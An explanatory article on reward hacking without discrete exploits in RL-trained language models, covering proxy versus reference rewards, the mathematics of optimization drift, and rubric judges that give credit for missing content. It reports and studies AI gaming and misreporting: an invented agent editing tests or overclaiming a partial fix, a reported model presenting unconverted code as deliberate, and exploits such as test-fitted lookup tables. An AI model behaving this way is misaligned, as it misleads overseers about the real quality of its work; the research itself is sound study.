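# Grader-pleasing behavior in language models that raises reward without a discrete exploit

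## What it means to please a grader without exploiting it

Grader-pleasing behavior is a change in a language model's output that raises its score in training by more than it improves the work. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. No grader measures quality perfectly, so a model can gain points without doing the task any better. Sometimes it does this by cheating outright, but it can also do it through habits of wording, layout and emphasis that nobody would call cheating.

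### Training against a grader

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide to a service that the company is now winding down, describes a short training loop. For each task in a dataset, the system draws several answers from the model, and the grader gives each a numerical score. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less probable. The system repeats this across the whole dataset, often more than once.

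This loop does not record why an answer scored well. OpenAI adds that the changes are gradual, and that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot learn it this way because there is no good answer to reinforce. So the method strengthens what the model already does some of the time. It also strengthens any feature that tends to accompany a high score, whether or not the designers intended it.

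Graders come in four kinds:

- A reward model is a second neural network. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of answers, and it outputs a single number that estimates how much a person would like a new answer.
- A rubric judge is a language model that scores an answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.
- A test suite is a set of small programs that run the model's code and check the results. The score is usually the fraction of tests that pass.
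- A person can read the answer and rate it. People are slow and expensive, so their judgments more often enter training through a reward model, or come in afterwards as a check.

Much of the recent evidence concerns the rubric judge. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the basic rule, which is to multiply each criterion's score by its weight and add the results. In practice the judge often marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also allows criteria for faults, and an answer earns credit for these when the judge finds the fault absent.

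Developers can mix these kinds. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for the same service, shows how to combine several scores with a formula, such as one that weights two checks equally.

All of these graders reduce a complex goal to one number. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the weakness shared by reward models, language-model judges and automatic checkers. Two very different pieces of work can receive the same score. In their example, a flawed grader cannot distinguish a valid proof from a fabricated argument.

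### Proxy reward, reference judgment and unearned reward

The grader's score is the proxy reward. Training maximizes it in place of the quality the designers want, which nobody can measure directly. The proxy is often weaker than it could be, partly because stronger graders cost more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a small judge, GPT-4o-mini, and used a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only once every 20 training steps, because it cost at least 20 times as much, too much to score every answer.

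The stronger judge in that experiment supplied a reference judgment, a better but still imperfect assessment of the same output that researchers use for evaluation and never for training. Some studies call it the gold reward, which overstates its accuracy. Mahmoud and colleagues built their reference from three leading models made by different companies, but they describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as ground truth. When they compared the panel's members with human graders in medicine and science, agreement was about 80 out of 100, roughly the same as agreement among human graders. A human expert can also supply the reference. OpenAI advises developers to suspect "grader hacking" when a model scores highly with a model grader but poorly with human experts.

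Unearned reward is the part of a gain in proxy reward that is not matched by a gain in the reference score. Suppose the average proxy reward rises from 0.60 to 0.90 over a training run, while the reference score for the same answers rises from 0.55 to 0.65. The reference gain of 0.10 matches only part of the proxy gain of 0.30, so 0.20 is unearned. If the reference score had fallen, all 0.30 would be unearned, and the model would also have become worse.

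The definition concerns gains because a gap at a single moment proves little. In the example the proxy already stood 0.05 above the reference before training began, and that may only mean that the grader is lenient. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the same idea into a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

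The bias term is the part of the judge's score that comes from things other than quality, such as length or flattery. In these terms, reward hacking, the general name for scoring well without doing what the designers intended, means that the average bias grows during training. Subtracting the starting score from the final score removes the bias only if the bias stays constant.

The weak point in this reasoning is that the reference judge may also make errors, and those errors may change with the model's writing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a widening gap between the two judges cannot rule this out, so they also examined which criteria the cheap judge wrongly credited and how the model's answers had changed.

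### One bug, fixed three ways

An invented example illustrates the difference between exploiting a grader and pleasing it. A program that splits restaurant bills rounds each person's share down to the cent and drops the remainder. When three people split 10.00, each pays 3.33 and one cent goes unpaid. A developer asks an agent to fix the bug and write a short report.

Three visible tests supply 50% of the grader's score, and in each of them the shares add up to exactly one cent too little. A rubric judge supplies the other 50% by checking whether the report identifies the root cause (weight 3), explains the change (3), states what the agent tested (2) and notes limitations (2). An experienced programmer provides the reference judgment. She adds three tests in which the shares fall two or more cents short, such as when three people split 20.00, and applies the same rubric while checking the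 report against the code.

In the honest version, the agent changes the program to count in whole cents and hand out the leftover cents one at a time. It then reports in three plain sentences what was wrong, what it changed and that the tests pass. It lists no limitations because it found none, so it loses the two points for that criterion.

An agent could also change the expected total in the test file from 10.00 to 9.99, make similar edits to the other two tests, and leave the program unchanged. It could then report that it found a mismatch in the totals, that it corrected the affected values, and that all tests pass.

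The agent might instead add one cent to the first person's share whenever the total comes up short. This fixes every case in the visible tests but fails whenever two or more cents are missing. In its report, the agent says it has "identified the root cause", a rounding issue, and fully resolved it. It uses phrases from the rubric as headings. Under "limitations", it warns that results may vary between environments and recommends checking with the finance team before release, but neither caveat concerns the bills that the program still gets wrong.

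| Version | Proxy reward | Reference judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Edited tests | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Partial fix with a pleasing report | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The figures follow from the weights. The honest version passes every test and meets criteria worth 8 points out of 10 on both assessments. The agent that edits the tests gets the same proxy score, but when the programmer restores the original tests, all six fail, and she accepts nothing in the report. The partial fix passes all three visible tests, and the judge finds that it meets all four criteria. The programmer finds that it passes three of the six tests, and she rejects the vague root cause and the irrelevant caveats, which leaves 5 points out of 10. The partial fix has the highest proxy score of the three, so a training algorithm comparing them would favor it over the honest repair.

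### Discrete exploits and diffuse grader-pleasing

A discrete exploit is an identifiable act that obtains reward by defeating the grader, such as editing the tests. Anyone who reads the agent's log can point to where it happened. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, uses a similar definition, in which an agent earns high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation process without accomplishing the task. Reading a hidden answer file would count. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post on terminology, describes another exploit that would count, in which a model rewrites the rule for comparing its output with other objects so that every comparison with the correct answer comes out true and every test passes.

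The partial fix with its polished report is an example of diffuse grader-pleasing, which has three characteristics. It raises the score more than it improves the quality of the work. It appears across many outputs as a shift toward features the grader overvalues. Each instance, on its own, could pass as ordinary style or an ordinary mistake.

The third mark makes the behavior hard to identify. Programmers often miss the two-cent case, many careful people add unnecessary caveats, and a team may simply prefer confident summaries, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing from one such report. But if needless caveats and unsupported claims of a complete repair become steadily more common over thousands of reports, while the repairs themselves get no better, ordinary carelessness is no longer a good explanation.

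Yang and colleagues illustrate how such a habit can spread. Many rubrics contain the same generic criterion, "well-organized". A model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary can satisfy that criterion on every prompt, whatever the answer contains, even though no single summary is objectionable. The forum post on terminology gives a smaller example, a grader that rewards the word "genuinely" more than its developers intended. A model that overuses the word gets some reward it hasn't earned, though most people would not call that cheating.

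Something similar to the invented report has happened in practice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, to convert a codebase to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model's report presented the leftover old code as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When the user asked directly whether it had converted the code, the model said it had not. This is one person's account of one task, so it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs.

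### A matter of degree, with or without intent

No sharp line separates a partial fix from an exploit. The agent in the bill-splitting example could have added the missing cent only when three people share the bill, or only for the three totals that appear in the tests, or it could have replaced the arithmetic with a table of the three expected answers. All of these would pass the same visible tests. Most programmers would call the extra cent a bug and the table a cheat, and they would probably disagree about the versions in between.

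Real agents cover a similar range. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combine those features. Some of the resulting programs had features that worked separately but failed together because the components did not share information. At the far end, one agent delivered a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line lookup table built around the test inputs. The study measures all of these on one scale, the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden ones, so it does not have to decide where cheating begins.

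Other researchers do draw boundaries, usually by mechanism. Wang and colleagues separate exploiting surface features, such as length, formatting and politeness, from interfering with the environment, for example by rewriting tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes several things called "reward hacking", including exploiting learned rewards, exploiting visible tests, tampering with the execution environment, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. These categories help in choosing a remedy, but they are less useful for a report like the one above, which combines code fitted to the visible tests with wording fitted to the judge.

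Neither kind of behavior requires the model to intend anything, because the training algorithm will reinforce a high-scoring habit whatever produced it. The forum post on terminology cites a well-known case of a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles collecting power-ups because that earned more points than racing. Explaining this doesn't require supposing that the boat planned to deceive its designers. The post concludes that whether a model is exploiting a faulty training reward depends on the model, the reward it trained on, and the reward the developers would have wanted, so behavior alone cannot establish it.

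Motive is less settled for current language models. Redwood Research suspects that most of the overselling it describes comes from learned heuristics more than from any goal the model actively pursues, and concedes that some of the failures may be innocent mistakes that more capable models would stop making. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a LessWrong post, calls the same behaviors "reflex-like, not reward-pursuit-like" because they persist even when the context gives the model good reason to drop them. Experiments are needed to determine whether some models also engage in reward-seeking, which means conditioning their behavior on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

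Diffuse grader-pleasing takes four main forms:

- A model repeats the rubric's wording or declares that it has met the criteria, and the judge gives credit for content that is not there.
- A model adds hedges, disclaimers and padding; *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making reward models more robust, lists Latin maxims without substance and legal disclaimers that replace the answer as two separate types of reward hacking.
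- An agent makes an overclaim, a statement in its report that its own record of actions contradicts.
- An agent fits its code to the tests that it can see, so that the program handles those cases and fails on others that the task plainly includes.

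## How optimization turns small grading errors into steady drift

Some of a model's answers already show each of these four habits, so the model does not have to discover them as it would an exploit. How much training increases a habit's frequency depends on how often the habit already occurs, how much extra reward comes with it, and how strongly training optimizes for reward.

### Reweighting the starting model

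Developers often don't let training chase the proxy reward without limit. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from where it started, and they measure that distance by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives answer y to some prompt, and π(y) for the same probability after training. Then:

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers

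The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. Two identical models are 0 nats apart. At 2 nats, a typical answer from the trained model is about seven times as likely as it was at the start, since e² is about 7.4.

With the penalty included, training aims to maximize:

average reward − β × KL

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β means strong optimization. This problem has exactly one best solution:

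π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

In this formula, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof that π* is the only model that maximizes the objective. For any model π, the objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every model, and the divergence is positive unless π is π*.

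Each answer therefore keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on nothing but its reward, however the answer earned it.

### Why a correlation is enough

Now take any measurable feature g of an answer, such as the number of caveats in it. Its average after training is its average over the starting model's answers, with each answer weighted by exp(r/β)/Z. Those weights average 1, so the change in g is a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

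change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

When β is large compared with the spread of rewards, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies:

change in the average of g ≈ Cov(g, r) / β

Both covariances describe the starting model, before any training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove these results for any bounded feature. They also prove a counterpart for best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from a model with fixed weights and keeps the one with the highest reward.

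For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the reward gap, where p is the share of answers with the feature and the gap is how much higher they score on average. Suppose 20% of a model's answers open with a bulleted summary, the summary adds 0.05 to the reward, nothing else affects the reward, and β is 0.1. The approximation gives a rise of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.1, or 8 percentage points. The exact formula gives 9, which raises the share from 20% to 29%. If the developers halve β, the share rises to 40% instead, and the model hasn't found a hole in the grader in either case.

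Rare exploits tend to spread late and suddenly, if at all, while common habits with a small reward advantage tend to spread early and gradually. Suppose one answer in a million contains a trick worth an extra 1.0 of reward. The same formula puts the trick in about 2% of answers at β = 0.1 and in more than 99% at β = 0.05. The approximation fails here because exp(r/β) grows much faster than r. In practice, the training algorithm also has to sample the trick at least once before it can reinforce it, and at one in a million that may never happen. The summary appears in every batch from the first step, so training can reinforce it right away.

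Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They used factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-n sampling to a different model. As predicted, sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on those where correction had.

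This is good evidence for the direction of the drift but weaker evidence for its size. The formulas assume an optimizer that reaches π* exactly, which real training only approximates. The controlled test also used selection among finished answers rather than reinforcement learning, though a model that developers had trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point.

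### Twenty-five small errors

An invented example shows how little of this any single answer reveals. Let the reward be

r = 0.8q + 0.6e

where q is the quality of an answer and e is the grading error. Both follow a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) over the starting model's answers, and they are independent. The reward then has a standard deviation of 1 as well, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its correlation with quality is 0.8. Most developers would be pleased with a grader that good.

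The error is the sum of 25 independent style features, divided by 5. Each feature is also standard normal. One might be the number of headings, and another might be the firmness of the closing sentence. Each feature has a weight of 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 in the reward, so it explains less than 1.5% of the variation in scores.

For normal variables the simple covariance formula is exact. With β = 0.5, the averages move as follows:

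- Reward rises by 1 / 0.5 = 2 standard deviations.
- Quality rises by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6.
- Total error rises by 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2.
- Each style feature rises by 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24.

The reward gain is 2, and the KL divergence is half its square, or 2 nats. Quality contributes 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 of the gain, and error contributes 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. Error therefore accounts for 36% of the gain, the same as its share of the variance in scores before training.

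An auditor who suspects one of the 25 features has to detect a shift of 0.24 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 270 answers each from the model before and after training (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.24²). If the auditor doesn't know which feature to suspect and tests all 25, correcting for the number of tests raises this to about 540. An auditor who used one feature to guess whether a single answer came from the trained model would be right about 55% of the time.

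The total error is much easier to detect because it has moved by 1.2 standard deviations, so 11 answers from each model would be enough. But measuring it requires knowing which features the grader overvalues and by how much, or having a better judgment of quality than the grader's.

### When the drift becomes harmful

So far the model has only improved. The proxy exaggerated the gain, but quality still rose by 1.6 standard deviations, because style features cost nothing in this version of the example. Usually they cost something in large amounts. A few headings help a reader and forty don't. To represent this, let the true value of an answer be:

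v = q − 0.5e²

The penalty hardly changes near the starting point, because the square of a small shift in e is much smaller than the shift itself, but it dominates further out. The table gives the change in each average from its starting level, in standard deviations for the first four measures and in units of quality for true value.

| KL (nats) | Reward | Quality | Total error | Each style feature | True value |
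|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 1.34 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| 4.5 | 3.00 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 9.9 | 4.45 | 3.56 | 2.67 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| 12.5 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.60 | −0.50 |

True value peaks near 2.5 nats and is back to its starting level by 9.9 nats. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the original. This is overoptimization, in which the proxy keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It is not visible in the reward column or in the style features, each of which has moved by only about half a standard deviation by the time the whole benefit of training is gone.

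The covariance formula holds at every stage of training, so it also locates the point where true value stops rising. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), a preprint on proxy optimization, states that reward rises while true value stalls or falls wherever reward varies across answers and its covariance with true value is zero or negative. In the example, the covariance between reward and true value is 0.8 among the starting model's answers, then shrinks during training and reaches zero when true value peaks. A grader can therefore pass every check on the starting model's answers and still be unreliable on the answers it scores later.

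The example makes the favorable assumption that grading errors are normally distributed, and so almost never extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, where a few answers get hugely inflated scores. Raising one answer's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence. If the grader overrates that answer by 200 units, the average reward rises by 2 with no improvement in the work. In the example, the 25 style features and quality together took 2 nats to produce the same gain. Large, rare errors therefore lead to something closer to an exploit than to the gradual drift that small, normally distributed errors produce.

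### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in real language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people and called its score the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90% of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3-type models against each proxy while recording the gold score. Since the gold model had supplied the labels, any gap between the two scores came from the proxy's failure to learn them.

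They found two formulas for the gain in gold reward. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and two fitted coefficients, a and b, that differ between the methods:

- For best-of-n sampling, gold gain = d × (a − b × d).
- For reinforcement learning, gold gain = d × (a − b × log d).

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also predicted the results well when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. KL for this method equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so those limits are about 6 and 10 nats from the starting model, while the best of 19 answers is about 2 nats away. The paper acknowledges that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near zero KL, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

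True value in the invented example has exactly the best-of-n form, with a = 1.13 and b = 0.36. The coefficients can also be roughly interpreted in terms of the example. Gao and colleagues link a to the part of the proxy's gain that selection wastes on noise, much like the 36% above. This waste makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of b, to answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. They give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping, and they had seen models produce very long answers for this reason.

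Several of their other results bear on how developers might limit the drift:

- Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so the gold score fell off less steeply. More training data helped as well, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance.
- Two sizes of trained model, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, had almost the same gap between proxy and gold, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL.
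- Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward available at a given KL. It worked like stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a KL figure is comparable only between runs of the same method.

Given the last result, the 2.5 nats in the invented example can't be used as a safe limit in a real training run.

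These experiments used models that are now several generations old, but the pattern has reappeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examined methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that these methods deteriorate in a similar way at high KL, sometimes before a single pass through the data. The survey also covers work on retraining the reward model with fresh human feedback, which slows overoptimization by less with each round. Gao and colleagues had predicted similar diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that splitting a run into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the gold reward, so each additional round adds less than the one before.

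A more capable grader may not prevent drift either. Wang and colleagues describe reward models that reason before giving a score. These models did better than ones that scored immediately in tests on fixed data, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when they served as graders in training.

### How much optimization the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K the KL budget, the furthest that the model may move from its starting point. In a simplified model where the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, they prove that no method can achieve a gain in true reward greater than:

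σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The quantity p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. It stands for how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others.

The gain is limited both by how far the model moves and by how much comparison data is available. Even with perfect knowledge of the true reward, a model that moves K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), just as reward in the 25-feature example rose by exactly 2 at 2 nats. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. On average, about 2pM of those answers suit the prompt. No method can do better than picking the best of these, and the best of many normal draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The paper also constructs a procedure that comes within a constant factor of the limit, even when the preference labels are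 noisy.

In practice, K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. Because the growth is logarithmic, doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra movement. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, justifies about 6 more nats and, if p is 1, raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%.

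To test the law, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its preferences. They varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward reached as n increased to 8,192. They repeated the analysis using the exponential reweighting described above instead of best-of-n.

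A curve based on √(log M) fitted these peaks closely. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, its R² (the share of the variation that a curve explains) was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a curve based on √M and 0.571 for a straight line in M. Across all proxies, the √(log M) curve's R² ranged from 0.970 to 0.992 without label noise, and from 0.947 to 0.963 with enough noise to change a third of the labels.

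A plain log M curve fit almost as well for the smallest proxy (0.990) and slightly better in two of the noisy cases, so the experiments are stronger evidence against fast growth than for the square root. The team also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones.

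The advice about K has the least direct support. The fitted curves describe how high the gold reward gets but do not test whether it peaks where K matches log(pM). Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, so the rule gives K's rate of growth but not its starting value. The bound also predicts only a plateau, but true reward falls beyond that point because a real proxy has errors that further optimization brings out.

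### What a smooth curve leaves open

In both sets of experiments, a reward model supplied the reference judgment. This makes large studies practical, but if the gold model overvalues a feature, the experiment counts that feature as quality. One prompt in the study by Gao and colleagues is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With n = 10, the proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", and the gold model scored it 0.48. With n = 30,000, the proxy selected an answer that described a pothole as a structural vulnerability, and the gold model scored it higher, at 0.55. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training among the things still to test.

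The smooth curves appear only after averaging over many questions. For the same riddle, the proxy score of the selected answer never fell as n increased, but the gold score rose from −0.52 to 0.48, fell to −0.34 for an answer about a tornado, and rose again to 0.55.

A smooth rise in average reward does not prove that the behavior behind it is diffuse. If the average unearned reward rises by 0.20, every answer may have gained 0.20 through slightly more pleasing habits, or one answer in five may have gained 1.00 through an exploit. A few exploits can also produce a gradual curve if they spread at different times on different prompts. The same is true of the proxy and reference curves that researchers have since plotted for rubric judges.

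Some curves that climb toward a plateau come from a single exploit. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model in training discovered a trick called AlwaysEqual, which makes the grader accept output that fails the task. The share of answers using it rose to nearly 65% over the final sixty steps. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when reward hacking will take over a training run, also reports that a model with very little hacking at first may find an exploit and amplify it rapidly. Someone who saw only the average scores from such a run could easily mistake the exploit for drift.

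Separating the two requires a breakdown by type of behavior. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) does this for models trained on math problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Every 10 steps, the model answers 100 test problems twice. For each family of loopholes, the researchers record the share of these 200 answers that belong to the family and are wrong, but that the judge still approves. They count exploitation as starting when this share is at least 5 percentage points above its initial level and remains so at the next check.

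A spreading exploit would cross such a threshold quickly. At 2 nats, the share of answers more than two standard deviations above the original average has risen only from 2.3% to 3.9% for each of the 25 style features, so none would cross a 5-point threshold, even though together they account for more than a third of the reward gain.

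## Credit for content that is not there: rubric wording and claims of compliance

A language model that grades answers against a rubric often gives credit when required content is missing, and training then makes such answers more common. A rubric should make gradual drift harder, because it replaces one overall impression of an answer with a list of specific requirements that anyone can read. But the model still decides whether the answer meets each requirement.

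### From criteria to reward

Each prompt has its own rubric, often written by another language model. The medical rubrics that Yang and colleagues used averaged about 30 criteria. The model in training does not see the rubric. It writes a group of answers, typically 8 or 16, and the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet for each answer. A program then converts each answer's marks into a reward. The training algorithm makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

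Mahmoud and colleagues give this formula for the reward:

reward = (sum of w × g over desired features + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over faults) / sum of |w| over all criteria

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative for a fault, and g is 1 if the judge finds the feature or fault in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The result always lies between 0 and 1. In their own training data every weight was positive, so only the first sum mattered.

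The rubric's weights are the same for every answer, so a model can gain reward only by changing the judge's marks. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of a wrong mark. A patient with a stent asks how often to return for checkups and whether this differs by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The judge marks it as met, even though the answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule.

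A single error like this can reverse what the model learns from an answer. Suppose the rubric offers 5 points for a checkup interval, 3 for asking about location and 2 for a warning about chest pain. The model writes four answers. Two give only the interval and score 0.5 each, and one gives only the warning and scores 0.2. The fourth gives the warning and the remark about regions, so it should also score 0.2. That is 0.15 below the group's average of 0.35, and training should make such answers rarer. If the fourth answer wrongly gets the 3 points for asking about location, it scores 0.5 and the average rises to 0.425. The answer is then 0.075 above average, and training makes it more likely.

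Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit." To test for it, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a particular criterion, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited in the full answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. In a control test, GPT-5.5 deleted general statements and left the required content alone, and the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits, respectively. Removing the required content therefore reduced credit, but by much less than it should have. The exact figures depend on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 made its deletions, since any leftover trace could justify some of the credit.

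Some criteria directly reward specific wording. Yang and colleagues reproduce a rubric with 16 criteria for a question that asks only at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two synonymous names for the injury to appear at least twice each. An answer that meets these criteria earns its points under the rubric, even though the repetition is useless to a parent. The model can't see the rubric, but over thousands of prompts it can learn which phrases rubrics tend to contain.

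### How false credit grows during training

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such errors accumulate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and separately on about 19,800 science prompts. In each domain they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any disagreement with the training judge is about how to apply the rubric, not what it should contain.

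Before training, they compared each judge's marks with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained model:

| Judge and domain | Agrees with panel | Credits wrongly | Refuses credit wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

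A developer might well accept the weak judge on these numbers, particularly in medicine, because it is much cheaper to run. But the numbers come from answers that have not yet been optimized to score well with that judge.

To see what happens next, the researchers checked the model's answers to 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. They looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met at the current check but not at the previous one. From these they calculated an exploitation rate:

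exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the model gains credit for criteria worth 10 points, and the whole panel rejects 4 points' worth, the rate is 40%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were no more resistant in the medical run with the weak judge. Their rates also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

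These rates cover only recent gains, so a rate of 65% does not mean that about two-thirds of the model's score is false. Some of those gains may come from borderline criteria that flip between met and unmet from one check to the next. The rate could also rise because the model has already made most of the genuine improvements it can, which leaves errors as a larger share of new gains. But requiring a unanimous panel makes the measure conservative, since a criterion that only two of the three members reject doesn't count.

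Better evidence of harm comes from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. (The paper puts this loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but the figures in its table give 19%.) The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Training with the weak judge still left the model better than it started, but the model lost part of its improvement while its training score kept rising. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between runs.

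### What the judge overlooks

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 compared the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence about the cause of each error, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. One of the study's criteria can illustrate all of them. It requires a statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which leads to hemodilution, or thinner blood. The answers here are invented:

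- **Part of a compound requirement (36.0% of cases).** The answer says that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass but never mentions the effect on the blood. The judge gives full credit for half of the criterion.
- **Implied content (34.6%).** The answer says that healthy pregnant women often have low hemoglobin readings. An expert could work out the reason, and the judge gives credit as if the answer had stated it.
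- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer says that pregnancy affects the blood in several ways. It is on the right topic, but the specific claim is missing.

The most common error within these types, at 32.9% of all cases, was accepting one required element when the criterion called for two. The judge's instructions limited credit to answers that met every part of a criterion, so stating the rule was not enough to prevent this error.

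The mix of errors hardly changed during training. It was also nearly the same in both domains and for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Reweighting would produce this pattern, where the model already wrote some answers that were vague or incomplete in these ways and training made them more frequent. But the categories describe the judge's mistakes and reveal little about the answers. A slightly vague sentence and an outright boast could both count as implied content, so the writing might change a good deal while the proportions stay the same.

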